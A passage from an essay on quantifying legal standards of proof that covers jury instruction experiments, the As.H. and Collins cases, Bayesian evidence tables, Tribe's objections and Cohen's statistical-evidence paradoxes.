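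The combined version did better in later work. Kagehiro (1990), in *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions*, reports that verdicts for plaintiffs fell as the standard became stricter when instructions used figures, either alone or with legal definitions. Legal definitions alone again failed to have this effect. She attributes the figures' success to people's familiarity with the 0-to-100 scale. That answers McCauliff's complaint about McBaine's plan, that jurors who hear only one phrase can't tell where it ranks. A juror who hears "71 per cent" knows that it lies well above half and well below certainty without hearing about any other standard.

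Climate scientists have had similar trouble conveying probabilities in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90 per cent. When David Budescu and colleagues asked 556 people in 2012 what the panel's phrases meant, their readings of "very likely" were between 65 and 75 per cent. The researchers found that a phrase and a number together communicated best. Readers could similarly take McBaine's "highly probably" to mean a lower probability than he intended.

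In the experiments, mock jurors found for plaintiffs less often when they were given a higher number, but this doesn't show that they applied the number they heard. Those who heard 51 per cent might have used 60, and those who heard 91 might have used 75, and the second group would still have found for plaintiffs less often. To find out which number jurors used, a researcher would also have to know how probable each juror thought the claim was.

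Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In *Determinations of mental retardation*, a University of Alabama thesis, 139 students read a transcript and decided whether the defendant had an intellectual disability. Both the standard of proof and the use of a figure affected their decisions. McKinlay (2017) had less encouraging results with 67 law students in *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*. He added "51%" to the usual civil instruction in some versions of a mock trial, and the evidence made the defendant's liability 70, 51 or 50.01 per cent likely. All three figures exceed a half, yet participants still failed to assign liability correctly. However, the evidence in this trial was a probability, and people may resist finding someone liable on such evidence even when they understand the standard.

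The wording of a definition can affect verdicts. In 1976 Norbert Kerr and colleagues told some of their 645 students that a reasonable doubt was essentially any doubt, and others that it was a substantial doubt. Those who heard the first definition were the least likely to convict. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries and listed the definitions of key legal terms among the factors with consistent effects on verdicts. Kerr's first definition plainly counts more doubts as reasonable than his second. The standard definitions of a preponderance and of clear and convincing evidence may fail because they don't give jurors such a plain contrast. Courts can therefore change the standard unintentionally when they adjust their wording. Critics made this charge against Colorado after it revised its model instruction in 2022 to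 mention a "real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty, according to *The effect of jury instructions on verdict thresholds and guilt perception*.

### A witness who was "seven or eight" sure

The survey of judges eventually helped to decide a case. Three or more young men robbed Michal Freedhoff in Washington in August 1998. Nearly a month later she picked four faces from nine photographs. When asked how certain she was on a scale of one to ten, she said "seven or eight" for two of them and six for the other two. One of the two she was more certain about was a sixteen-year-old whom the courts call As.H. She repeated her rating at his trial, and the judge found him guilty although no other evidence connected him with the robbery.

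Two of the three District of Columbia Court of Appeals judges in *In re As.H.* (2004) voted to reverse the finding. Judge Schwelb reasoned that if Freedhoff was seven or eight parts in ten certain, there was a 20 to 30 per cent chance of innocence, and that this is a reasonable doubt as a matter of law. He cited Weinstein's poll and what he called a "Chicago study", which was actually Simon's national survey, quoted at third hand. He wrote that "very few judges, if any" would have accepted 80 per cent, and that all of them would have found 70 per cent too low.

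Schwelb was wrong on both points, according to Simon's figures. Nearly a third of her 347 judges put reasonable doubt at 80 per cent or lower, and 27 put it at 70 or lower. Even the summary Schwelb quoted says that most of the judges who did not choose 100 or 90 to 95 per cent chose 80 or 85. He accused the government's lawyers of giving a misleading picture of the same study because they mentioned only the lower answers.

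Judge Farrell, dissenting, called the attempt to quantify reasonable doubt "a search for fool's gold". He argued that two people who are equally sure may choose different numbers, and that one person may choose different numbers from one moment to the next. Freedhoff had called herself "very certain", and she may have thought that anything above eight meant absolute certainty, which the law doesn't require. Farrell added that if she had said 85 per cent instead of 80, her figure would have been well within the range of Weinstein's poll.

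He is right to object to treating one casual rating as exact, but Freedhoff's numbers were not arbitrary. If we read her four ratings as probabilities, with 0.75 for "seven or eight", they add up to 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.7, the number of robbers we would expect among the four faces. At the trial she remembered three. That may be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect from a careful witness.

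Both opinions also discuss only briefly the difference between a witness's confidence and a court's, which had already caused trouble for Bentham's thermometer. The trial judge had to decide how probable it was that As.H. took part, given that a witness in these circumstances was this sure. Research might show that such witnesses are right more often than they think, or less often. Schwelb emphasised that the witness had seen strangers at night and under stress, and that people are worse at recognising faces of another race. These points suggest that the court should have been less confident than the witness was.

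This gives the majority a better argument than the survey does. The trial judge had only Freedhoff's identification to go on, and no reason to think her more reliable than she thought herself, so he had no basis for being surer than she was. Schwelb came close to saying this in a footnote. He agreed with Farrell that reasonable doubt is hard to quantify, but based the result on the doubt of the only identifying witness. If the police had found her electronic organiser in As.H.'s bedroom, the same "seven or eight" could have been part of a strong case.

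## Collins, Tribe and the case against giving jurors a number, 1968 to 1971

In *As.H.*, a witness gave a number for her own certainty, but at a 1964 robbery trial in Los Angeles, the prosecutor supplied the numbers himself. The appeal prompted the main academic dispute over whether jurors should hear numbers at all.

### The odds against the Collinses

Somebody pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in an alley and took her purse. She looked up and saw a young blond woman running away. A neighbour saw a woman with a blond ponytail get into a yellow car, driven by a Black man with a beard and a moustache. The police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins, who had a yellow car and broadly fitted the description. But Brooks could not identify Janet at the trial, and the neighbour had been unsure of Malcolm at a police line-up. As Justice Sullivan recounted in *People v. Collins* (1968), the prosecutor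 called a mathematics instructor to explain the product rule, and then proposed a probability for each feature:

| Feature | Assumed probability |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1/10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1/4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1/10 |
| Woman with blond hair | 1/3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1/10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1/1,000 |

Multiplied together, these come to 1 in 12 million. The prosecutor invited the jurors to take this as the chance that the Collinses were innocent, and added that the real figure was more like 1 in a billion. The jury convicted them both. Malcolm appealed, and the California Supreme Court reversed his conviction.

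No evidence supported any of the six figures, and the instructor had admitted that he couldn't say how common yellow cars were. But the argument would have failed even with accurate figures, because the prosecutor had multiplied them as if the features were independent. Most men with beards also have moustaches. If nine in ten do, the probability that a man has both is 9 in 100, not the prosecutor's 1 in 40. That correction alone changes his result from 1 in 12 million to about 1 in 3.3 million.

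The prosecutor had also confused the probability that an innocent couple would match the description with the probability that a matching couple was innocent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the prosecutor's fallacy. If 12 million innocent couples could have been in the area, about one would match by chance. The description alone would then make the Collinses about as likely to be innocent as guilty.

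Sullivan made a similar point in an appendix, where he calculated that if at least one of 12 million couples matched, the chance that at least two did was about 41 per cent. Michael Finkelstein, a lawyer, and William Fairley, a statistician, objected that if one couple in 12 million has these features, a population of 12 million should contain just one such couple. Tribe replied that this would be right if somebody had measured the frequency in a known population, but the prosecutor had only multiplied guesses.

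The same mistakes can occur when a real expert supplies the starting figure. At the English trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died within about two years of each other, a paediatrician put the probability of one sudden infant death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543. He squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the multiplication ignored genetic and environmental causes that could affect both children. The result also means little unless it is compared with the probability that a mother would kill two babies. The jury convicted Clark of murder, and an appeal court eventually reversed the verdict.

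### Finkelstein and Fairley's table

In the *Harvard Law Review* in 1970, Finkelstein and Fairley proposed that an expert witness should show jurors how much a match proves. The expert would use Bayes' theorem, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. In terms of odds, the theorem is

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

This is the rule behind the calculation for Bentham's two witnesses. The likelihood ratio, the measure Kaplow uses, here compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false.

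Tribe sets out an example from Finkelstein and Fairley. The police find a woman's body in a ditch. Her boyfriend had quarrelled violently with her the night before and had hit her before. The knife that killed her bears a palm print like his, of a kind found in one person in 1,000. Suppose a juror who has heard about the quarrels, but not about the print, puts the probability that he used the knife at 0.25, which is odds of 1:3. Finkelstein and Fairley assumed that a guilty man would certainly leave such a print, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.001, or 1,000. The print therefore raises the odds to 1,000:3, a probability of 0.997.

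They worked out the results for a range of prints and starting probabilities, including these:

| Share of people with such a print | Starting at 0.01 | Starting at 0.25 | Starting at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.997 | 0.9997 |

Each juror would choose a starting probability based on the other evidence. The expert would then show the jury the row for this kind of print, and each juror would read off the result. Finkelstein and Fairley expected jurors to be surprised by how strongly a match and a moderate suspicion together point to guilt. In their informal survey, most people estimated a lower probability without the theorem than they would have reached with it.

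Bayes' theorem can help defendants too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of blood at a crime scene that matches the defendant and would match 5 per cent of unconnected people. Someone who commits the prosecutor's fallacy will think it 95 per cent likely that the blood is the defendant's. If the probability was 1 per cent before the match was considered, the theorem raises it to only about 17 per cent.

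### Figures that crowd out other evidence

Laurence Tribe was a law clerk at the California Supreme Court when it heard *Collins*, and he drafted much of the opinion. In *Trial by Mathematics*, he argued against Finkelstein and Fairley's proposal and against almost any use of such methods in front of a jury.

Koehler, in *The Probity/Policy Distinction in the Statistical Evidence Debate*, complains that people who argue about statistics in court often don't make clear whether they doubt their value as evidence or object to them on other grounds. Tribe made both kinds of objection and kept them separate. He argued that numbers would produce more wrong verdicts, and also that they would damage trials even if verdicts became more accurate. Most of his arguments concern how jurors handle evidence. Only his argument about announcing an acceptable risk applies directly to a numerical standard of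 proof.

Tribe predicted mainly that jurors would neglect whatever they couldn't count, and his best evidence was a mistake by Finkelstein and Fairley. They had overlooked the chance that a murderer would leave no print, because he wore gloves or wiped the knife. More seriously, they had overlooked the chance that somebody would plant an innocent man's knife at the scene, with his print already on it. Tribe gave each of these two possibilities a probability of 0.1. The print is then 0.9 probable if the boyfriend used the knife and about 0.101 probable if he didn't, so the likelihood ratio falls from 1,000 to about 9. The juror who started at 0.25 should end at 0.75, not 0.997.

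On Tribe's figures, the rarity of the print hardly matters any more. If only one person in a billion had such a print, the answer would still be 0.75, because a rare print can't rule out a frame-up. A probability of 0.1 for a frame-up is high, but even at 0.01 the answer would be about 0.965, or odds of about 27:1, compared with the 333:1 that the expert would have shown the jury.

Tribe acknowledged that he had used Bayes' theorem to expose this mistake, but said he objected to the formal use of mathematics at trial, not to mathematical analysis. Jurors would see the figure 0.997, but they would have no evidence about the probability of a frame-up and so no figure for it. He concluded that measuring some of the important factors and not others could lead to more mistakes than measuring none. He had the same worry about figures that describe only a group, such as one company's share of the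 blue buses in a town.

Experiments are needed to find out whether jurors give numbers too much weight. Thompson and Schumann (1987) describe legal writers as divided between Tribe, who feared that jurors would give statistics too much weight, and those who thought they would give them too little. The second group included Finkelstein and Fairley, and Saks and Kidd, who discussed mathematical aids for fact-finders in *Human Information Processing and Adjudication* (1980). A few appeal courts had excluded figures for how common a matching feature is because they expected jurors to overvalue them, but most jurisdictions admitted them. At that time nobody had directly studied how people evaluate such figures.

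Tribe also thought that numbers would lead jurors to focus on the wrong question. In his example, 0.997 is the probability that the boyfriend used the knife to kill, but murder also requires a state of mind, and Tribe could hardly imagine statistics about what this defendant intended. If the jury puts the probability that a man who used the knife in this way meant to kill at 0.8, the product rule gives a probability of only about 0.8 that the boyfriend both used the knife and meant to kill. Tribe considered this the easiest to correct of the problems he raised, since a judge could give the jury a special instruction or ask it separate questions.

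### The starting number and the presumption of innocence

A juror needs a starting probability to use the table. Tribe doubted that most people could turn a vague suspicion into a number, and thought it might be pure chance whether a juror picked 0.33 or 0.43. With a print shared by one person in 1,000, both figures lead to a result above 0.99, so the choice makes little difference. It matters much more when the other evidence is weak. A juror who starts at 0.01 ends at 0.91, while one who starts at 0.001 ends at 0.50. Few people could say which starting number better describes a faint suspicion.

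The starting probability must also leave out the match, or the juror will count it twice. That is difficult if the police chose this suspect because of the match. Other evidence can overlap in less obvious ways. In one of Tribe's examples, a fifteen-minute robbery took place between 3:00 and 3:30 in the morning. One witness saw the accused half a mile away at 3:10, and another saw him there at 3:20. Either sighting alone makes him more suspect, since he was nearby in the middle of the night, but together they clear him because they leave no fifteen-minute gap for the robbery. Bayes' theorem gives the right answer here only if the juror asks how probable the second sighting is *given the first*. Tribe thought that only a trained mathematician could understand a method with all these conditions.

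Tribe's next objection applies even if jurors make no mistakes. A juror who must name a starting probability has to decide how much weight to give the accusation itself. If she is realistic, she may count whatever she supposes the prosecutor knows, including information that the rules of evidence exclude. She will also have formed a view of the defendant's guilt before hearing his side. Tribe accepted that many jurors already suspect that most defendants are guilty. He valued the presumption of innocence as a rule about how to treat people and as an assurance to the accused that nobody will judge him, even tentatively, until he has finished speaking. Making jurors put their suspicion into figures would undermine that assurance.

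Finkelstein and Fairley's procedure could easily avoid part of this problem. The expert could show the table at the end of the trial, and jurors wouldn't need to say which column they had used. Tribe replied in a footnote that the order in which things happen at trial matters less than the order in which the juror reasons, since the juror must still assess guilt while ignoring some of the evidence. That is true, but jurors surely also form impressions during an ordinary trial, before they have heard all the evidence.

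A judge could also tell jurors to start with a very low probability of guilt, as if the police had picked the defendant at random. Tribe rejected this solution because he thought it would make the final probability far too low. He imagined prosecution evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1,000. A juror who starts at 1/2 ends above 0.99, but one who starts at 1 in 200 million, roughly the population of the United States at the time, ends at about 1 in 200,000.

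The second result, which Tribe called "evidently understated", is right if the evidence is that weak. Evidence that would also point to one innocent person in every 1,000 would point to about 200,000 people across the country. The result seems absurd only because a real prosecution would also show that the defendant lived nearby or knew the victim. Those facts are evidence too, and each would raise the odds. A juror who moves from 1 in 200 million to 1/2 merely because the defendant was charged is relying on what Tribe didn't want her to use. A very low starting probability therefore fits the presumption of innocence fairly well, provided that jurors then count everything the prosecution proves. Günther's low starting probability has a similar aim.

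### Announcing an acceptable risk

A juror who uses the table ends up with a probability of guilt that never quite reaches 1. If it is 0.95, she knows she would be convicting a man who has one chance in twenty of being innocent. Tribe suspected that it was immoral to convict in that state of mind, but he didn't insist on this. He argued instead that a legal system benefits from not having to proclaim such a risk. In his view, proof beyond a reasonable doubt requires jurors to be as close to certain as people can reasonably get. By holding to that standard, a society assures the accused that nobody is knowingly sacrificing him for the safety of others.

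Tribe also rejected Harlan's explanation of the reasonable-doubt standard, which relied on the harm done by each kind of mistake, because he thought it did not fully justify the standard. He took Harlan's aim to be that wrongful acquittals should outnumber wrongful convictions, a reading that DeKay disputes. Tribe argued that this aim requires only a stricter standard than the ordinary civil one, such as clear and convincing evidence or a probability of 9/10, and not the "subjective state of certitude" that the Supreme Court's majority in *Winship* had stressed.

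The prosecutor in *Collins* unintentionally gave Tribe an illustration. After presenting his odds, he called reasonable doubt the most "hackneyed, stereotyped, trite, misunderstood concept in criminal law". He told the jurors that an innocent person might be convicted "on some rare occasion", and that life would be intolerable if nobody took that risk. He was using a figure for the evidence to persuade the jurors to relax the standard of proof. But his figure was tiny and wrong, and the argument would have been much less attractive if he had put the risk at one in two.

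Finkelstein and Fairley answered Tribe later in 1971. The simplest reply to this objection, which defenders of numbers still make, is that the risk exists whether or not anyone states it. If a jury convicts a man at a probability of 0.95, the risk that he is innocent is the same when the jurors call themselves "sure". Tribe had conceded that some mistaken convictions were inevitable, but he saw a great difference between a system that makes some mistakes despite every jury's best efforts and one that tells juries to aim at a 1 per cent rate of mistakes.

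This distinction has some merit, since people judge a surgeon who loses one patient in a hundred differently from one who plans to lose one in a hundred. But a judge who tells jurors to convict only if the probability of guilt is above 0.99 is not asking them to convict innocent people. The threshold only sets an upper limit of 1 in 100 on the share of convictions that are wrong. Kaplan made the same mistake of treating a threshold as a target in his remark about convicting one innocent person in 200.

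The traditional phrase also implies a risk of false conviction. According to a history that Pi and colleagues summarise, and that some historians dispute, early English jurors acquitted if they had any doubt at all, because they believed that a false conviction would damn their souls. Convictions were rare, and by the late eighteenth century courts had replaced this practice with the reasonable doubt standard, which lets jurors set aside fanciful doubts. A court that tells jurors to ignore some doubts publicly accepts that a few of those doubts may be justified.

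Tribe's own description of the standard has a worse problem, because the greatest certainty attainable "in the circumstances" varies from case to case. If a robbery had one witness and no physical evidence, the jurors may be as sure as anyone could be and still be only 80 per cent sure. Nobody wants them to convict just because they could not be surer. To explain why they should acquit, Tribe needs a threshold, meaning a minimum level of certainty that applies to every case.

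Tribe's objection is much stronger against reading jurors a number than against using one to think about what the standard should be, and he partly agreed. He sketched a method in which a lawmaker first finds out which results are possible, such as convicting 80 per cent of the guilty and 1.2 per cent of the innocent, or 90 per cent and 2.5 per cent, and then chooses the combination she prefers. This answers one of his complaints about Kaplan's formula, that it leaves out how many innocent people come to trial and how easily evidence can mislead a jury. Still, he thought a community would find it hard to insist on the rights of the innocent after calmly deciding to convict 12 innocent defendants in 1,000 to convict more of the guilty.

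Günther's threshold of 0.57 for shoplifting shows the difference between the two uses. A judge who read it out would be telling jurors that they may convict someone with a 43 per cent chance of being innocent. Many people would take that as a reason to change the threshold, and they would not have noticed the problem without the calculation.

### The jury's moral task

Tribe regarded a trial as partly a ritual. In his view, a jury finds facts, but it also stands between abstract law and the people it affects, and brings the community's values to the case. He feared that jurors given a formula would think their job was mechanical and forget this wider role. He even found some wisdom in trial by battle, because it at least reflected what people of the time believed.

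Tribe also disliked the surprising results that Finkelstein and Fairley expected. Suppose that a juror starts out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty, and that each of three independent pieces of evidence would by itself raise it to 10 per cent. Tribe calculated that together they raise it to 93 per cent, because each multiplies the odds by 11. Most people would guess much lower. Tribe thought that the state shouldn't punish people on evidence that ordinary people don't find intuitively convincing, because the public would then find the courts even more alien than it already did.

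This point about public confidence is serious, and it would apply even if jurors never misused a figure. But it assumes the public would prefer an intuitive mistake to a surprising truth. The correct answer in the blood match example above is also surprising, and the intuitive answer of 95 per cent could send an innocent man to prison. Tribe would let defendants use some calculations that he would forbid prosecutors to introduce. If an expert says that a trace "almost certainly" came from the accused, the defence could ask how many other people would match. Tribe thought the prosecution should then be able to answer with figures too.

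The argument has less force against a numerical standard of proof. A jury told to convict only if the probability of guilt is above 0.95 would still decide whom to believe and whether the conduct was dishonest or cruel, and it could still acquit out of mercy, as Ligertwood says juries sometimes do. The number would take away only the jurors' freedom to decide how much doubt is too much. Tribe had a good reason for leaving them that freedom. The voters who matter most to a legislator may be people whom the police seldom arrest by mistake, so a legislature could lower the threshold at little risk to them. Jurors are more likely to come from the groups that a lower threshold would put at risk.

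### The argument from equal treatment

That freedom can lead juries to treat like defendants differently. Suppose two defendants face the same charge and the same evidence, and both juries think guilt 88 per cent probable. If one jury takes "beyond a reasonable doubt" to mean 85 per cent and the other takes it to mean 95 per cent, the first will convict and the second will acquit. Saunders's argument from equal protection rests on such cases, and according to *Legal Standards By The Numbers* he applied it to other vague standards as well as to reasonable doubt.

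A number would remove only one source of unequal verdicts. Even with a threshold fixed at 90 per cent, one jury could put the probability of guilt at 88 per cent and acquit, while another put it at 92 on the same evidence and convicted. Saunders's constitutional argument also covers too much, because it would apply to the "reasonable care" standard in accident cases, about which juries must differ as well. But Saunders has identified a real unfairness, and it is worse in a criminal trial than in a dispute about money. Tribe's reasons for vagueness concern what a trial expresses to the accused and to the public. It is hard to see how they could comfort a convicted defendant who learned that another had been acquitted on the same evidence.

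Pi and colleagues add that judges are inconsistent, because they refuse to quantify reasonable doubt yet quote Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Sir John Fortescue had put the number at twenty, and Sir Matthew Hale at five. If Fortescue's and Hale's numbers measure how many times worse it is to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one, they correspond to conviction thresholds of about 0.95 and 0.83. But most judges who quote such ratios probably mean only that convicting the innocent is much worse, which doesn't imply a threshold.

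### What courts let judges tell jurors

Defence lawyers have tried to bring numbers into jury instructions by quoting Blackstone. In *Coleman v. State* (1887), an Indiana court upheld a trial judge's refusal to tell jurors that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Pi and colleagues report that courts have uniformly rejected such requests.

Many courts won't let judges define reasonable doubt even in words. The U.S. Supreme Court said in 1954 that explanations of the phrase don't usually make it clearer. Kentucky's highest court forbids lawyers to define it at any point in a trial, and Oklahoma's criminal appeals court calls it "self-explanatory". But jurors and judges in the surveys gave different answers when asked what the phrase means, so it isn't self-explanatory.

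A Nevada trial judge told jurors that, on a scale from 0 to 10, the civil standard was just above 5 and reasonable doubt was about seven and a half. The state supreme court reversed the conviction in *McCullough v. State* (1983), holding that reasonable doubt is "inherently qualitative" and that any attempt to quantify it may lower the prosecution's burden. The reversal was plainly right on the facts, because seven and a half corresponds to odds of only three to one, lower than most of the judges in Simon's survey would have accepted. But that is an objection to the number she chose, and a judge who said 9.9 would hardly have made the prosecution's task easier. The court's broader reasoning is better as a practical warning that some trial judges will choose low numbers if they are allowed to improvise.

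Courts are more willing to put a number on the civil standard, because its wording implies one. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* cites *Brown v. Greene*, a 2009 federal appeals decision, as stating that a preponderance requires at least 50.1 per cent. But the Supreme Court held in *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) that "quantification into percentages" is impossible for probable cause, which the police need to make an arrest.

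Tribe describes a Swedish parking case, reported in 1962, in which the court was much bolder. A driver had left his car in a one-hour zone. An officer noted the positions of the air valves on two of its wheels, at one o'clock and eight o'clock, and found them in the same positions more than an hour later. The driver said that he had left and returned to the same space. The court calculated that two wheels would stop in their old positions by chance once in 12 × 12 = 144 times, and held that this left a reasonable doubt. It added that if the officer had checked all four wheels and found their valves in the same positions, the chance of 1 in 20,736 would have been enough to convict.

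Like the prosecutor in *Collins*, the court assumed independence, although a car's wheels turn more or less together. It also treated the probability of a match as the probability that the driver was innocent. Even if 1 in 144 had been the right figure for the wheels, the probability that this driver was telling the truth would have been lower than that, because drivers rarely leave a space and get the same one back within the hour.

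## Whether a high probability is enough: Cohen and the dispute over statistical evidence since 1977

Tribe mainly feared that jurors would misuse numbers. Since the 1970s, philosophers and lawyers have also argued over cases in which the number is accurate, everybody understands it, and it puts the plaintiff's case above the threshold, yet many people feel that the plaintiff should lose. The evidence in these cases is bare statistical evidence, which gives the share of a group for whom a claim is true but nothing specific to the person sued or accused.

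### The bus, the rodeo and the prison yard

One night in February 1941, a woman driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, swerved to avoid an oncoming bus and hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". She sued Rapid Transit, the only company licensed to run a bus line on Main Street, but the trial judge directed a verdict for the company. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*, the state's highest court agreed with him. Because a private or chartered bus could also have used the street, the court held that the chances perhaps "somewhat favor" her claim but that this was not enough, and it repeated the demand in *Sargent* for actual belief.

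Nobody in the case had produced any statistics, but the evidence included the company's timetable. It scheduled a bus to leave Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a thirty-minute trip that included Main Street. The plaintiff was driving towards the Highlands and met a bus coming the other way. A Rapid Transit bus should therefore have been on that route, going in that direction, at one o'clock. This is better evidence than the court's remark about chances suggests, and it concerns that night rather than buses in general.

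In his example, Tribe replaced the timetable with a number. A blue bus runs somebody down, and the only evidence about whose bus it was is that the defendant operates four-fifths of the blue buses in town. Tribe explained that you are "four-fifths certain" the defendant is responsible if you would bet on it as readily as on drawing a "True" card from a shuffled deck in which 80 of the 100 cards are marked "True". He accepted 0.8 as a reasonable figure at the start of the trial, but thought the plaintiff should lose at the end unless she could explain why she had no better evidence.

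Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, argues that a verdict for the plaintiff seems to minimise the risk of error. In 100 such accidents, finding for every plaintiff would produce about 20 mistakes, and finding against every plaintiff would produce about 80. But the same company pays for all 20 mistakes. Tribe complained that the owner of four-fifths of the buses, however careful, would pay for all the unexplained accidents, while its rivals would pay for none of the ones they caused.

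A court could avoid this by ordering the company to pay 80 per cent of each plaintiff's damages. The company would then pay the same total as if it were liable only for the 80 accidents it caused. The California Supreme Court did something similar in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), dividing liability for a harmful drug by market share because the injured woman could not find out which company had made it.

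Cohen set the problem at a rodeo, where 1,000 people are in the seats and everyone agrees that only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether a spectator called A paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that A did not pay is 0.501, so the organisers would win a case against A under a threshold of 0.5. Cohen thought this manifestly unjust when there is a 0.499 probability that A did pay. The organisers could also sue everyone else on the same evidence. At $10 a seat, they would win $10,000 in court on top of the $4,990 they had taken at the gate.

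The total is absurd, but the rule barely affects the number of mistakes. If all 1,000 spectators lose, 499 verdicts are wrong, and if they all win, 501 are. Slight further evidence can also reverse the result. Suppose A testifies convincingly that he paid, and that people who paid are 1 per cent more likely than gatecrashers to sound convincing. The odds that he didn't pay fall from 501:499 to 501:504, so he wins.

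In 1979 the law professor Charles Nesson described a prison yard case in which no such detail would help the defendant. Shaviro reports the example with 25 prisoners, one of whom hides in a shed while the others murder a guard. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, 99 of 100 prisoners take part, and no evidence shows which one did not. If a prosecutor charges one of the 100 at random, the probability of guilt is 0.99, well above the usual figure of 0.95.

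Kaplan's formula seems to support convicting all 100. If a wrongful conviction is 10 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, as in Blackstone's ratio, convicting everyone does 10 units of harm through the one wrongful conviction, while acquitting everyone does 99 units through the 99 wrongful acquittals. Acquitting everyone would do less harm only with a ratio like Franklin's, which is 100, and the difference would be slight.

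The challenge to legal probabilism consists of three statements that can't all be true:

1. A claim is proved if its probability exceeds the threshold.
2. The probability exceeds the threshold in these cases.
3. A verdict for the claimant would still be wrong.

The main answers differ in what they do to the threshold:

| Effect on the threshold | Answer |
|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | The probability is lower than the statistic suggests |
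| Leaves it alone | The probability must come from information about causes |
| Leaves it alone | The reluctance to give a verdict is a bias |
| Adds a condition | The evidence must also be reasonably complete |
| Adds a condition | The evidence must also have a causal link to the disputed fact |
| Adds a condition | The fact-finder must also know that the claim is probable |
| Abandons it | Support depends on which ways of being wrong the evidence has ruled out |
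| Abandons it | Courts choose the better explanation |
| Abandons it | The evidence must warrant the claim, and warrant is not a probability |

### Cohen's grades of support

Cohen blamed the complement rule, which requires the probabilities of the two sides' cases to add up to 1. If the organisers' case has a probability of 0.501, A's must have 0.499, as if the two sides were dividing a fixed amount of merit. But lawyers sometimes say that the defence is equally good in two lawsuits while the plaintiff's case is better in one of them, which would be impossible under this rule. Cohen wanted to compare the strength of the two sides' cases instead, allowing both to be strong or both to be weak.

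His alternative, inductive probability, grades a conclusion by how many relevant ways of being wrong the evidence has ruled out, starting with the most important. Suppose a steward at the rodeo testifies that he saw A climb over the fence. People who climb a fence to get into a show usually haven't paid. In a simplified version of Cohen's method, the court lists what could make that conclusion wrong here:

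1. The steward mistook someone else for A.
2. The steward is lying.
3. A had paid earlier, gone out and climbed back in.
4. A climbed in and then paid an official.

If the court learns that the steward stood ten feet away in daylight and has no quarrel with A, the first two possibilities are ruled out and the claim reaches grade 2. Evidence that nobody had left the grounds before A climbed in would raise it to grade 3. The grades are ranks, like places in a race, so grade 2 out of 4 doesn't mean a probability of 0.5.

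The head count alone doesn't rule out any way of being wrong about A, even the most obvious one, that he was among the 499 who paid. The claim that he didn't pay therefore stays at grade 0, as does the claim that he did. The organisers have the burden of persuasion, so they lose. The prosecution loses in the prison yard case for the same reason.

This resembles what a good cross-examiner does, and it explains why excluding one more possibility can seem to matter more than raising the percentage. The main criticism is that the grades don't measure how often verdicts will be wrong. Suppose stewards misidentify a spectator in 1 case in 100 and lie in 1 case in 100, but 40 per cent of the people who climb this fence have already paid. At grade 2, the probability of the claim against A is then at most about 0.59.

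Cohen could reply that the third possibility belongs at the top of the list, but it belongs there only because it is so common. He therefore needs frequencies to set up a method that was supposed to work without them. The head count would also leave the claim at grade 0 even if 999 of the 1,000 spectators had climbed the fence.

Cohen wrote that his system officially tolerates only one kind of injustice, in which a side loses because it argued its case less well than it might have. He thought this would be the fault of that side, its lawyers or its witnesses. That explanation is too easy, because the victim of a hit-and-run on an empty street loses even if she has put her case as strongly as anyone could.

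Cohen's complaint about the complement rule can be answered within ordinary probability, which can measure both how probable a claim is and how strongly the evidence supports it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the complaint with a rumour that the defendant spent the night of the crime in a bar. The rumour is weak evidence that he did, but surely not strong evidence that he didn't. Suppose the probability that he was in the bar was 0.10 before the rumour, and the rumour has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. The probability rises to about 0.12. The probability that he was elsewhere is still about 0.88, but the rumour lowered it from 0.90, so the rumour doesn't support the claim that he was elsewhere.

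### Missing evidence

David Kaye, a legal scholar who defended the use of probability, argued in 1979 that the probability in such cases is lower than it looks. In his view, if a plaintiff produces only a statistic, the court should ask why, since a bus accident may leave other evidence, such as paint, a driver's report or a passenger who remembers the bump.

Suppose a plaintiff who sues the right company finds no other evidence in 1 case in 10, and a plaintiff who sues the wrong company finds none in 5 cases in 10. The absence of other evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1/5. It lowers the odds that the company with four-fifths of the buses is responsible from 4:1 to 4:5, a probability of about 0.44, so the plaintiff loses under the ordinary threshold.

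Tribe had made the same point in 1971, and thought it would defeat a plaintiff even if the company owned 99 per cent of the buses. The same likelihood ratio would lower the odds that the bus was the company's only from 99:1 to about 20:1, a probability of about 0.95. To bring the odds below even, plaintiffs who had sued the wrong company would have to fail to find further evidence more than 99 times as often as those who had sued the right one. Tribe therefore needed his second reason for this case, that plaintiffs would stop looking for other evidence if a statistic was enough.

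Kaye's answer doesn't work for the prison yard. In that example there is, by stipulation, no other evidence, and its absence is equally likely whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability remains 0.99. The rodeo is similar, although there a court has a practical reason to find against the organisers, because they could have avoided the problem by printing tickets.

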